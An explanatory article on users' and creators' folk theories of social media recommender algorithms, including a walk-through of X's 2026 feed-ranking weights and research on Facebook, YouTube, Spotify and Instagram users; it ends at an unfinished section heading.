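# Folk theories of algorithms: when users say that a recommender system wants, punishes or manipulates

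## What does a feed-ranking algorithm do, and what is a folk theory of one?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, out of many, to show a particular person. Social networks, video sites and music services all depend on one, since each holds far more material than anybody could look through. On a social network, its most visible job is feed ranking, which means sorting candidate posts or videos by a score the software computes for each viewer. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different posts, and neither sees the calculation. Feed ranking is roughly what people mean by "the algorithm", although in everyday speech they often use the word for moderation rules, advertising and the company itself as well.

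Users still explain the results. They say that the algorithm wants them angry, has punished them for not posting for a week, or is hiding their friends' posts. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, and for more than a decade they have collected them in interviews and surveys and tested some in experiments. Many of the theories attribute an aim or a grudge to the software. Such a theory can still accurately describe what happens on the screen, so it shouldn't be dismissed for that reason alone. Judging one requires knowing what the software does between a user opening the app and seeing the first post.

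### One feed request

The feed-ranking system of X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented. In August 2026 the company published much of the code that assembles its default "For You" feed, including the numerical weight given to each kind of reaction. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, lists those weights and outlines the system. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author read the repository with the help of AI, follows a single request from start to finish. Other platforms differ in the details, and X revises its system, so the description below covers only X's feed as of August 2026.

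A request begins when somebody opens the app or pulls down to refresh. The software first gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Other components, chiefly Phoenix, find posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Phoenix represents the viewer numerically, based partly on recent activity, and retrieves posts whose own numerical representations closely match. This narrows millions of possible posts to a few thousand. The software also removes duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words.

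Phoenix next predicts how the viewer will react to each candidate. It does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model released by the company xAI. For each candidate, the network estimates how likely the viewer is to do each of about sixty things, including liking the post, replying, copying its link, following its author, muting its author and reporting it. It also estimates a few quantities, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. Engagement is the industry's term for reactions that a platform can measure, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. The network does not estimate whether a post is good, true or even relevant.

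A separate and much simpler step turns the sixty estimates into one number. The software multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

where the sum runs over all the actions on the list. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top.

A network learns to predict the probabilities in that product from records of what users did before, while X's staff set the weights in a configuration file and can change them in a minute. The system therefore has two objectives, meaning quantities that it is built or trained to increase. The network is trained to make accurate predictions, and the ranking step selects posts with a high weighted sum. X has commercial reasons for preferring one set of weights to another. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that companies generally tune their feeds for session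 length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

### The weights, and two posts

According to Antipov, the August configuration weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5 and a copied link at 20. The negative weights were larger in magnitude, at −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

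The formula uses the probability that a viewer will report the post, not the number of people who already have, so many users are wrong to read the weights as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers clarified this in a comment they added to the code the day after the release. They also explained that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score. Even with that weight, if a report is a thousand times less likely than a like, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (0.234 for every 0.5).

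Suppose a viewer's candidate posts include a pleasant one and an infuriating one. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation uses only three of the roughly sixty terms.

| Predicted action | Weight | Pleasant post: probability | Contribution | Infuriating post: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
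| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.127** | | **0.193** |

The infuriating post ranks higher because this viewer is more likely to reply to it, even though they are five times less likely to like it and five times more likely to report it. The formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly question, and none of its three terms measures anger.

Small changes in the probabilities would reverse this result. The order would flip if the predicted chance of a report on the second post rose from 5 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. It would also flip if the predicted chance that the viewer copies the pleasant post's link rose by a third of a percentage point, since copying carries a weight of 20. The probabilities are made up, so the example shows only that a formula of this kind can rank an infuriating post above a pleasant one without containing a term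 for anger. We would need measurements to know whether real people reply more to posts that infuriate them, and whether real feeds favour those posts.

### After the sum

After computing the weighted sum, the algorithm makes several adjustments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* attributes most of the feed's character to them. That may be an overstatement, but they can change the order of the two posts above.

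One adjustment keeps a single author from filling the screen. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent. If the infuriating post were its author's second in the batch, its score would drop from 0.193 to about 0.121, just below the pleasant one. Another adjustment multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. That discount alone would lower the infuriating post's score to about 0.145, still above the pleasant one. Few users would guess that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts they do follow.

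When two people follow each other, the software raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Another step spreads out similar posts. The software then picks fifty posts in order to show about thirty-five, because separate visibility rules remove some after ranking. These rules are stricter for strangers' posts than for those of followed accounts. Finally, the software may reorder the remaining posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

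To save computing time, the software can cache the candidate posts it has scored and reuse them for three minutes after a request. Someone who refreshes within that time may get nearly the same posts again and could easily conclude that the algorithm is insisting on them.

### What X has left out

Few companies publish anything like this, but researchers have still found X's releases inadequate. Their complaints are about different releases, and later releases fixed some of the faults in earlier ones.

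Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. The documentation included a set of weights, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a reply that drew a response from the post's author counted as much as 75. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), objected that the code lacked key parameters, the features that the model took as inputs, the model's own weights and the data. (The model's own weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, and are separate from the ranking weights in the formula above.) Platforms also adjust their ranking weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, and Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time that analysis appeared.

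The January 2026 release covered the new system built on Grok's design, but it was a step back in one respect, because X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and thought nobody could use it for real oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, pointed out that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the trained model the code needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data above all, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

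Thickstun's deeper worry was that, as neural networks do more of the ranking, even the company's own engineers become less able to see the reasons for a given result. Releasing the code can't fully address this. Gregor Wiedemann makes a related point about a Grok-based release in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He says earlier versions of the code openly showed preferences for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, whereas a transformer now controls the selection. A preference that a network learned from its training data won't appear in any line of code.

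In May, X (2026) followed with a version of the prediction pipeline that outsiders could run, and on 13 August it published a release that included the ranking weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, an extract from a TechCrunch report, reports that the new codebase is 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. The release answers the complaint about ranking weights but not Foroughifar's. As Antipov notes, X supplied synthetic data for experiments, not the histories of real users. Outsiders can now see how much a predicted reply counts, but they cannot learn from the repository which posts the working system predicts a given person will reply to. The repository also does not prove that X's servers run the code in it. Researchers still depend on experiments and audits to learn what feeds do to people. In an audit, they compare the outputs of a platform's algorithm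 with a baseline to infer from outside what it does.

### How researchers came to study users' explanations

Even specialists who can read the code have to infer much of what a feed-ranking algorithm does, and ordinary users have to infer nearly all of it. Some years ago, many users did not know that an algorithm ranked their feeds.

In 2015 Eslami, Rickman, Vaccaro and colleagues published *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, which much of the later research builds on. They interviewed 40 Facebook users about the News Feed, which Facebook had been filtering and ranking for years. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know this and thought the feed showed everything their friends had posted. The researchers had built a tool, FeedVis, that displayed all the posts by a participant's friends beside the posts Facebook had shown. Many participants were surprised, and some were angry,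 particularly when the missing posts came from family or close friends.

The participants' earlier beliefs are more interesting than the percentage. They had noticed that certain people never appeared in their feeds, and they often assumed that those friends had chosen to leave them out, when the software was responsible. This is an example of intention attribution, which means explaining an outcome by an aim, wish or attitude ascribed to someone or something. Much of the later literature concerns people who attribute intentions to the algorithm. These users made the reverse mistake because they didn't know about the algorithm and attributed its effects to their friends' intentions.

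The anger did not last. By the end of the session most participants were content with their feeds, and when the researchers contacted them again two to six months later, their satisfaction was about the same as before. Many had become more active on the site and felt more in control of it. With 40 participants, the study is too small to show how many Facebook users in general were unaware of the filter in 2015, and its percentage is no guide to the present, now that "the algorithm" is a household word. It did show that people already had explanations for what they saw in their feeds before anyone told them about the filter.

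### Folk theories and their neighbours

Researchers in this field usually take their definition of a folk theory from *Algorithms Ruin Everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017). It defines folk theories as the intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain the outcomes, effects or consequences of a technological system, and that guide how they react to the system and behave towards it. The study used 102,827 tweets with the hashtag #RIPTwitter, which spread in early 2016 after a rumour that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with a ranked one. Most of the users had not yet encountered the ranking system they were theorizing about, which shows that folk theories can rest on hearsay as well as personal experience.

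Psychologists and designers use a related term, "mental model", for a representation in a person's head of how a device works, which the person can use to predict what the device will do. The belief that "each reply pushes a post further up" is a simple mental model of a feed. Somebody who thinks "they push posts with lots of replies because fights keep us here" has a folk theory, because the belief adds a reason why the mechanism exists and a party who benefits. Folk theories can also be vaguer than mental models. "It just hates me", for example, gives a person very little basis for predicting what the feed will do. Researchers do not always keep the two terms separate, and many beliefs would count as both.

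Taina Bucher's "algorithmic imaginary" is a wider notion than a folk theory because it includes moods as well as beliefs. In her 2017 article of that name, the media scholar drew on the experiences of 25 Facebook users to describe how people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and what this imagining makes possible. The moods include unease at an advertisement that seems to draw on too much personal information, and disappointment when a post gets no likes. Bucher also argued that the imaginary helps to shape the algorithm itself. The feed request above shows how this could happen, since users who change what they click on because of what they imagine also change the records the system uses for its next predictions. Unlike a mood, a folk theory makes claims about how something works, so one can check whether it is correct.

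### Three questions to put to a folk theory

The claim "the algorithm wants me angry" combines several claims, and the evidence may support some of them but not others.

Anyone who believes the claim should expect posts that anger them to appear more often, or higher up, than they would under another ordering, such as a chronological one. A researcher can test this without deciding whether the system wants anything.

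A folk theory may predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Willett Kempton found that many Americans treated a thermostat as a kind of valve, turning it up higher to warm the house faster. An ordinary thermostat actually switches the furnace on and off around a set temperature, but the valve theory still correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel. Similarly, a user might blame a feed full of infuriating posts on a heavy weight on replies when the cause is the accounts they follow, their own habit of arguing, or a bad week in the news. Changing the suspected cause while holding the others fixed would show whether it matters. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the infuriating post in the example would score −0.047 and the pleasant one 0.047, reversing their order.

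The hardest of the three questions is whether there is an aim and whether it belongs to whoever or whatever the claim says it does, since "wants" can mean several things. The ranking software has an objective in the thin sense that it puts high scores first. The people who chose the weights had aims in the ordinary sense, perhaps more conversation or more advertising revenue. The author of the infuriating post may have wanted to infuriate people. Or nobody may have wanted the anger, and it may have resulted from optimization pressure, the steady push that an objective, training or repeated testing exerts on what a system shows, whether or not anyone intends the result. A user who says that the algorithm wants them angry could therefore be right about what appears on the screen, and even right that the ranking formula put it there, but wrong that anyone or anything aimed to make them angry.

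## How do users explain what appears in their feeds?

When researchers ask people why a post is in their feed, most answers describe how people think the system works. For example, people say that they see a friend's posts because they often like that friend's posts, or that text posts reach more people than photos. Fewer say that the algorithm wants something, and many who do seem to mean the company that runs it. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with a few dozen people at a time, so it is much better for identifying explanations than for estimating how many people believe each one.

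### Ten theories from 40 Facebook users

Later researchers often compare their findings with the catalogue of folk theories in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), by Eslami, Karahalios, Sandvig and colleagues. Eslami's team interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the News Feed algorithm had selected, using FeedVis, the comparison tool from Eslami and colleagues' 2015 study. Participants quickly came up with theories once they could see what the algorithm had left out.

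The researchers sorted the answers into ten theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* illustrates each theory with a remark from the study. The last column below contains an assessment of each remark.

| Theory | What its holders believe | Does it ascribe an aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with somebody, the more of their posts you see | No |
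| Global Popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people | No |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video | Partly: "they" cut the audience for photos and videos |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you, such as members of the same club | No |
| Original Content | Your own photo travels further than one you share from another page | No |
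| Control Panel | Your settings and past choices, such as hiding a horoscope, shape the feed | No |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | People who post constantly crowd out everybody else | Yes, to other users, who might flood a feed to bury a message |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful, perceptive and impossible to know | Not an aim, but Facebook perceives things about you |
| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often | No |
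| Randomness | Facebook shows a random portion of each friend's posts | No |

None of the ten theories gives the algorithm a wish of its own. The Eye of Providence comes closest, since it treats Facebook as an observer that understands people. One man saw very liberal posts from his friends and concluded that Facebook had worked out his politics, but he did not say what Facebook wanted with the information. This may be partly because participants were asked how the feed chooses posts, and people naturally answer that question by describing a method.

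When the researchers asked participants how they would change what their feeds showed, the participants relied on only two of these theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Users can act on these two, but they can do little about randomness or an all-seeing eye. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of a way to make the changes. One woman, asked how she would get Facebook to show her a cousin's story, said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

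### What people think the machinery responds to

Personal Engagement recurs in later research. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, interviewed 18 university-educated viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Germany and Costa Rica, all without training in computing. The participants named several influences on their recommendations, including what they had watched and searched for, but no single influence dominated. Some also thought that YouTube finds people with similar tastes, or that it distinguishes working hours from evenings at home. They could usually name an influence but not explain how it worked; one said only that sharing a video "has consequences".

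In 2024 a researcher interviewed 30 social media users in Indian cities, mostly upper-middle-class people in Delhi, and published the results in 2026. Most of them believed Instagram responds to what they scroll through and like. Some believed it also responds to what their friends do. One woman worried that her searches would show up in other people's feeds, since theirs seemed to show up in hers. Many also believed Instagram draws on what they do elsewhere, including Google searches and WhatsApp messages, and a few thought it listens to conversations in the room.

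All of these are claims about inputs, and one could check them by changing the input. They can still include other people's intentions. Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray's 2015 study of Facebook, which Alvarado and colleagues summarise, used written answers to a survey question about whether the News Feed showed every post by a person's friends. Rader and Gray found six kinds of belief:

- There is no selection, and the feed shows everything.
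- Friends decide who may see their posts, and leave some people out.
- The feed doesn't show what users would prefer unless they intervene.
- The News Feed is to blame for posts that a user missed.
- Something must be selecting posts, because the feed shows odd patterns.
- An algorithm filters the posts.

A person who doesn't see a cousin's wedding photos in their feed could blame the cousin for not sharing them or the software for hiding them. The feed looks the same in both cases, and only a comparison like the one FeedVis provided, between everything friends posted and what the feed showed, would reveal which explanation is right.

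### The company behind the feed

Users' beliefs about a company's motives usually build on their beliefs about how its feed works. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), a study of 28 people aged 19 to 25, quotes an Instagram user who thought that celebrities and verified accounts go to the top because Instagram makes money from celebrities and none from ordinary people. The user could be right about who goes to the top but wrong about the reason, or the other way round.

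Three of the YouTube viewers suspected that people could pay for a place in the recommendations, and two believed that YouTube employs psychologists to keep people watching. Viewers expressed stronger feelings when they talked about these beliefs than when they talked about watch histories. One said of the recommendations that "it has to do with money and that is a pity". In India, some users said that Instagram exists to bring business to its owners, and one thought its purpose was to encourage people to shop at three or five in the morning.

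French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, identified a view of Facebook and Twitter that they called "the corporate black box". Alvarado and colleagues, writing three years later, go too far in presenting the company as an influence that earlier research had not explored.

In Norway, Brita Ytre-Arne and Hallvard Moe found that people regard algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or commercially exploitative. Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, found all five views in interviews with 20 Instagram users of various nationalities, and added three more. Some users thought they could control their algorithm. Some saw a feed as a picture of its owner's interests and identity, and used other people's feeds to judge those people. Others thought algorithms shape people's perceptions, opinions and behaviour.

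"Exploitative" suggests that somebody profits at the user's expense, and "controllable" is a claim about mechanism. But "confining", "reductive" and "influential" describe a feed's effects on people, not how it produces them or whether anybody intended them. A person can believe that Instagram has changed their opinions without believing that Instagram, or anyone who works there, set out to change them. Such users shouldn't all be counted as thinking that the algorithm manipulates people.

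### A buddy who watches

The richest examples of people giving a recommender system a personality come from Costa Rica. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 self-described heavy users of the music service. They then held four focus groups with another 22 people and asked them to draw how Spotify worked. The researchers identified two main theories among the participants.

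In one folk theory, Spotify is a sort of person who watches you and recommends music in return. Participants called it "my little buddy" or "a little dummy" and drew it with eyes, legs and a smile. When it recommended too much, it became "a very annoying dude". They knew it was watching them and mostly accepted this in exchange for good recommendations. Pablo, a 23-year-old engineer, found the surveillance "a bit scary" but shrugged it off.

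In the other theory, Spotify is a machine that users can train. Users who held this theory drew boxes and circles, and called Spotify "a very long code" or "a feedback control system". In their view, listening to a song or deleting it gives Spotify feedback that gradually makes its recommendations more precise. Even these users drew comparisons with living things. Juliana, a doctoral student, described deleting a bad recommendation with a "no, no, no", as one might correct a puppy.

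Even the theory that Spotify is a buddy includes a testable claim about how it works. Users who held this theory tended to think that Spotify averages the tastes of similar people, such as those of the same age, and recommends what is typical of them. Those who saw it as a machine expected it to calculate a taste unique to them. Both groups thought that it takes account of listening habits, moods and the characteristics of the music.

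It is harder to tell whose aims users are describing when they talk about Spotify as a buddy. Maria, a focus-group participant, said that "he wants us to be friends because he is making money", and that he feels nothing behind his smile. She treats the company and its software as one insincere person with the company's motive, which is reasonable enough for someone who deals with both through the same app.

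Sometimes users personify the system only as a figure of speech. One of the YouTube viewers imagined the recommender system thinking, "Attention, it is now 9 p.m., the boy is probably off work". The underlying belief is that YouTube takes the time of day into account. An Indian user who called Instagram "a very brainy person, whatever it is" may have meant little more than that its recommendations were good. Others even give recommendations a spiritual meaning, and creators, whose income may depend on their reach, often speak of punishment. But few, if any, ordinary users in these studies clearly believe that the software wants something its owner doesn't.

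### How common are these beliefs?

French and Hancock had by far the largest samples. They asked 3,375 people for metaphors for how they understood Facebook's News Feed and Twitter. With a second sample of 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies items people tend to endorse or reject together. They repeated the analysis with 1,597 more people. They found four theories for both platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

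This is good evidence that users outside Costa Rica also compare recommender systems to people, as Costa Rican users did with the buddy, since an assistant and an observer are both roles a person could fill. It does not show how many users believe in either, because a factor is a pattern in people's answers, not a group of people, and the same person might find both descriptions apt. Anyone asked for a metaphor also has to compare the feed to something else, so a person who says that the News Feed is like a stalker may still know that it is a sorting program.

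A German project comes closer to measuring how widespread the beliefs are. Its researchers interviewed 30 internet users and found five theories, which they turned into 19 statements for a survey of 331 people. They set quotas for age, gender and education so that the sample would resemble the population. The survey found wider support for the ideas that algorithms serve economic interests, respond to a person's own behaviour, favour what is popular and sort people into categories. It did not find wide support for the fifth theory, which the researchers called "algorithmic thinking" and which holds that algorithms on different platforms are connected and communicate with one another. This theory seems the closest of the five to treating algorithms as agents. The project surveyed only one country, once, and its results give little evidence of how people would answer if asked whether an algorithm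 has wishes.

Some people may have no theory of algorithms. In an older survey of Norwegians by Gran, Booth and Bucher, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, 41 per cent of respondents reported no awareness of algorithms. Sixteen of the 18 YouTube viewers knew about its recommendations. But YouTube labels its recommendations as such, and the researchers had deliberately recruited regular users, so the difference doesn't show that awareness rose between the two studies or that YouTube's users are unusually alert.

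The way participants were recruited limits what all of these studies can show. Siles and colleagues chose heavy users because they expected them to have thought about the recommendations, and found them through a university's social media pages. DeVito and colleagues put up flyers on and around an American campus. The Indian participants were mostly well off, and several contrasted their own understanding with the ignorance of "the masses". People with little schooling hardly appear in these interviews, and they might explain their feeds differently.

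### What the question puts into the answer

In the YouTube study, the influences people named depended heavily on how researchers asked. Participants first drew a map of everything they thought influenced their recommendations, and they mentioned their watch history, their searches and the similarity between users or videos. Once they had run out of ideas, the interviewers suggested further influences taken from YouTube's own statements. Many participants then agreed that subscriptions, comments and likes mattered, although nobody had brought these up unprompted. A questionnaire containing only the suggestions would have made comments look like a popular explanation.

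People do not accept every suggestion. Two viewers rejected the idea that their location made a difference. But agreement with a suggestion is weaker evidence of a belief than an explanation offered unasked. The interviewer in India therefore avoided the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions, and most participants used it before the interviewer did.

Questions about what a system is may encourage people to personify it. In one Costa Rican focus group, the interviewer asked participants how they would define Spotify. The first answered "Someone very intense" and the second called it a stalker. A third, Gloriana, said she wouldn't want to humanize it, but her alternative, "an online hacker", was also a person. We can't tell whether all three already thought of Spotify this way or whether the first answer set the pattern. Because participants influence one another, group discussion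 is useful for seeing how people build an explanation together but is a poor way to count how many held it beforehand.

The number of theories in each study also reflects how its researchers grouped the answers, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that users had more ideas. Siles and colleagues focused on two theories because these were the most coherent and the most representative of their data. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, which drew on 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States, reports seven, grouped under agency, context, trust and feelings.

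Even comparisons between lists of folk theories can be wrong. Alvarado and colleagues liken their viewers' belief in the influence of their own watch history to Global Popularity, although that theory is about how many other people react to a post. Personal Engagement would be a better match. This mismatch supports the argument by Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, that research on people's understanding of algorithms is growing fast without a cohesive framework.

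### Where the theories come from

Most users explain their feeds by drawing on what they have noticed on the platform itself, as 89 per cent of the 28 participants did in the study by DeVito and colleagues. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram favours nearby people, because her American friends' posts did not seem to get priority over those from home. Another had noticed a button for seeing less of a certain kind of content, and inferred that Facebook must take a post's content into account. A third thought his brother's Instagram recommendations mixed cats with wrestling because the brother liked cat pictures and had probably once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it.

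Half of the participants combined their own observations with information from friends or the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, because strangers' posts appeared there after a friend commented on them. This participant became convinced when a boyfriend, who had read the same thing on Reddit, repeated it. Someone who interviewed only this participant might wrongly think that two people had independently confirmed the theory.

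Stories like this pass on information, and Schellewald argues in *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism*, an ethnographic study of TikTok, that they also prompt people to start thinking about their own dealings with the algorithm. Users also apply ideas about one platform to another. Juliana, for example, assumed that Spotify's algorithm worked like Netflix's because both kept recommending the same things.

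DeVito and colleagues found that the people who relied only on their own observations all had above-average web skills, while those who relied only on outside information all had below-average skills. They suggest, plausibly, that skilled users may be better at reading clues on the screen. But 89 per cent of the 28 people used clues from the platform, so only about three relied entirely on other sources, which is too few to support a general rule.

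Culture may affect which explanations seem natural, although this is hard to establish by studying a single country. The researcher in India connects the belief that friends' activity shapes one's feed with the importance of relationships in Indian culture. Yet the participant with the boyfriend, interviewed in the American Midwest, had noticed the same thing on Facebook, so a feature of the platform could explain both cases. The Costa Rican researchers have a better case when they link complaints about "intense" recommendations to local ideas of how a friend should behave, because they are explaining the character people gave Spotify, not what the software did.

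### Holding several theories at once

People also hold conflicting theories. The Instagram user who thought that celebrities get priority because they bring in money also believed that the platform boosts someone who posts after a long silence, as if pleased to have them back. Many other users believe that the platform punishes people for taking a break. A woman in India called the platform "pretty powerful" but then said that users were at least as powerful. Gloriana didn't want to humanize Spotify, but she had drawn it as a creature with eyes, arms and legs.

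Users' explanations of their feeds can be inconsistent partly because people assemble them piecemeal. Cognitive science research reviewed by DeVito and colleagues suggests that folk theories are often fragmentary and that the people who hold them care little about consistency. Someone who learns one thing about the algorithm from a missing post and another from a news article has no particular reason to compare them, and can keep both if each helps them decide what to post.

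Siles and colleagues offer a more social explanation, borrowed from the sociologist Ann Swidler, who compares culture to a kit of tools that people use as they need them. Talking about feedback loops lets an engineer sound like an engineer, and treating Spotify as a friend makes it easier to accept its suggestions and discuss them with friends. When one focus-group participant described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student asked whether she was an arts major. But Pablo, who called Spotify a little dummy, was also an engineer, so profession does not fully determine how people talk about it.

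Many of these beliefs are also easy to change. In the second part of their interviews, DeVito and colleagues asked participants to build a model of the feed from cards listing the influences they had mentioned, then gave them more cards with influences from earlier research. One participant tripled the number of factors in the model. Another had stated a theory as fact, but called it a guess when challenged and revised it. The researchers classed 17 of the 28 participants' theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. People with rigid theories tended to draw elaborate conclusions from what they had seen on the platform, with little input from anyone else. One of them rejected every new card, saying they trusted their own observations.

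## Does the algorithm punish creators, as many of them say?

Platforms sometimes penalise creators by showing their work to fewer people, but a fall in views is weak evidence that this has happened. Views can also fall because a classifier has mistaken a post for spam, a model predicts that people won't care for a new video, or somebody else has uploaded a better one. Creators can rarely tell which of these happened, and those who depend on views for income can lose money if they guess wrong.

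### Agent, gatekeeper and drug dealer

In 2019 Eva Wu, Emily Pedersen and Niloufar Salehi described three characters that YouTube creators give the algorithm when they talk about it. They identified these characters by interviewing nine YouTubers aged 18 to 30, watching 245 minutes of video in which eleven others discussed the algorithm, and reading creators' forums. Pedersen's master's report, *My Videos are at the Mercy of the YouTube Algorithm* (2019), describes these methods and shares much of its text with their joint paper.

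Some creators described the algorithm as a talent agent who picks people to promote. One said that "you wanna be friends with the YouTube algorithm". Others described a gatekeeper between creators and viewers, whose current priorities creators have to work out. The third character is a drug dealer who wants only to keep viewers on the site as long as possible and favours any creator who helps. Creators used this character to explain what they liked least about YouTube, such as the success of clickbait.

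None of these characters has the job of punishing people. An agent can neglect a client, and a gatekeeper can turn someone away, without accusing them of anything. Some complaints do describe something like punishment, though. One interviewee said that a creator who took a month and a half off to make a short film would lose "hundreds of thousands of followers".

The team also ran an online poll in which creators repeatedly chose between two descriptions of the algorithm and could add their own. Forty-three people cast 572 votes. Each description's score, from 0 to 100, estimates how often it would beat another picked at random. "A curator that decides what will and will not be seen" scored 73, and a partial judge of which videos get promoted scored 66. Voters had added both of these themselves. The drug dealer scored 47, and a talent manager who helps a channel grow scored 26. These voters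 evidently found the algorithm's power over them easier to recognise than its help, but 43 people from a few forums can't be taken to represent YouTubers in general.

The interviewees also did not make a living from their videos. The researchers chose hobbyists with fewer than a million subscribers, and half had fewer than 5,000. *The Algorithm Is like a Mercurial God*, a conference paper by Buder, Osario Krauter and colleagues (2025), comes closer to covering people who depend on the platform. It draws on interviews with 30 German-speaking YouTube creators, who described the algorithm as opaque, largely unpredictable, powerful, intentional and human-like. They also felt that it communicated with them through their metrics, which constantly ranked them against one another. How they saw the algorithm depended on their experience with it.

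Seeing the algorithm as a mercurial god fits the idea of punishment better than seeing it as an agent. But it is a worse theory, because someone who believes the god's moods are unpredictable can attribute any bad week to displeasure and any good week to favour.

Creators often object when others describe the algorithm as if it were a person. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* (2025) analysed 144 posts that mentioned algorithms on r/NewTubers, a Reddit forum for people starting a channel. Many newcomers attributed human qualities to the algorithm, and others frequently replied that it is a technical system and that the quality of the videos matters. They are right that the software has no feelings, but their emphasis on quality is also a folk theory, because the system can still overlook good videos.

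### Comparing notes

Creators form these beliefs partly by talking to each other. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online between 2015 and 2018. She also interviewed ten vloggers, most of them full-time, and nine others in the industry, including talent agents. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies about recommender algorithms that creators develop and share to stay visible and keep their income steady. She argues that this informal talk is a real source of knowledge for people whom the platform tells very little.

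One vlogger described messaging friends to ask whether they were "having a terrible week too", which is a sensible first test. If everyone's views fell in the same week, YouTube probably hasn't singled out one of them, though it may have changed its software, or good weather may have kept viewers away. A drop in only one person's views could be a penalty, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations.

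Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had stopped showing subscribers every new video from the channels they followed. The American vlogger Rachel Levin had already asked fans on Twitter to send pictures of their subscription pages, and received 41 images from several countries. Such a picture can show that a video was missing for one person, but not how many others missed it, because fans who answer a tweet are not a random sample. Still, the creators suspected the right feature, since Pedersen reports that YouTube announced in 2018 that it would experiment with the subscription feed.

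Gossip can also spread rules that nobody has checked. In one public exchange, a vlogger reassured another that, according to YouTube's own guide, the algorithm "rewards you for uploading" fifteen minutes of video a week. Creators who believe this will naturally expect to be punished for a week without uploads.

The most serious accusation in Bishop's study came from Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, who said that YouTube's algorithms push white, middle-class creators and then recommend others who look and talk like them. Bishop acknowledges that Victory could not prove this, but notes that the vloggers with good experiences of the algorithm were often white and middle-class. Such a disparity could arise without anyone penalising black creators, because a model that learns from viewers' past choices can reproduce their prejudices. Creators would lose income either way, so showing that there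 was no punishment would not show that the system was fair.

In an animated video from 2017, YouTube told creators that to get the algorithm to like their videos, they should "get the audience to like your videos". This is partly right, because the system predicts viewers' reactions. But viewers can only like what they have seen, so the advice doesn't help a creator whose videos the system rarely shows.

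Creators who believe advice about mastering the algorithm may end up blaming themselves for poor results. *Learning the algorithm* (Urban, 2026) analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm and found that they commonly present visibility as something a disciplined creator can optimise by studying metrics. Urban argues that creators are much more able to interpret metrics and form hypotheses than to influence results reliably, so they take responsibility for results they don't control. The sample may exaggerate how widely creators believe that visibility can be learned, because people who make videos about mastering the algorithm have an obvious reason to present it that way. Still, the study suggests that creators don't always blame the algorithm.

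### Four causes of a fall in reach

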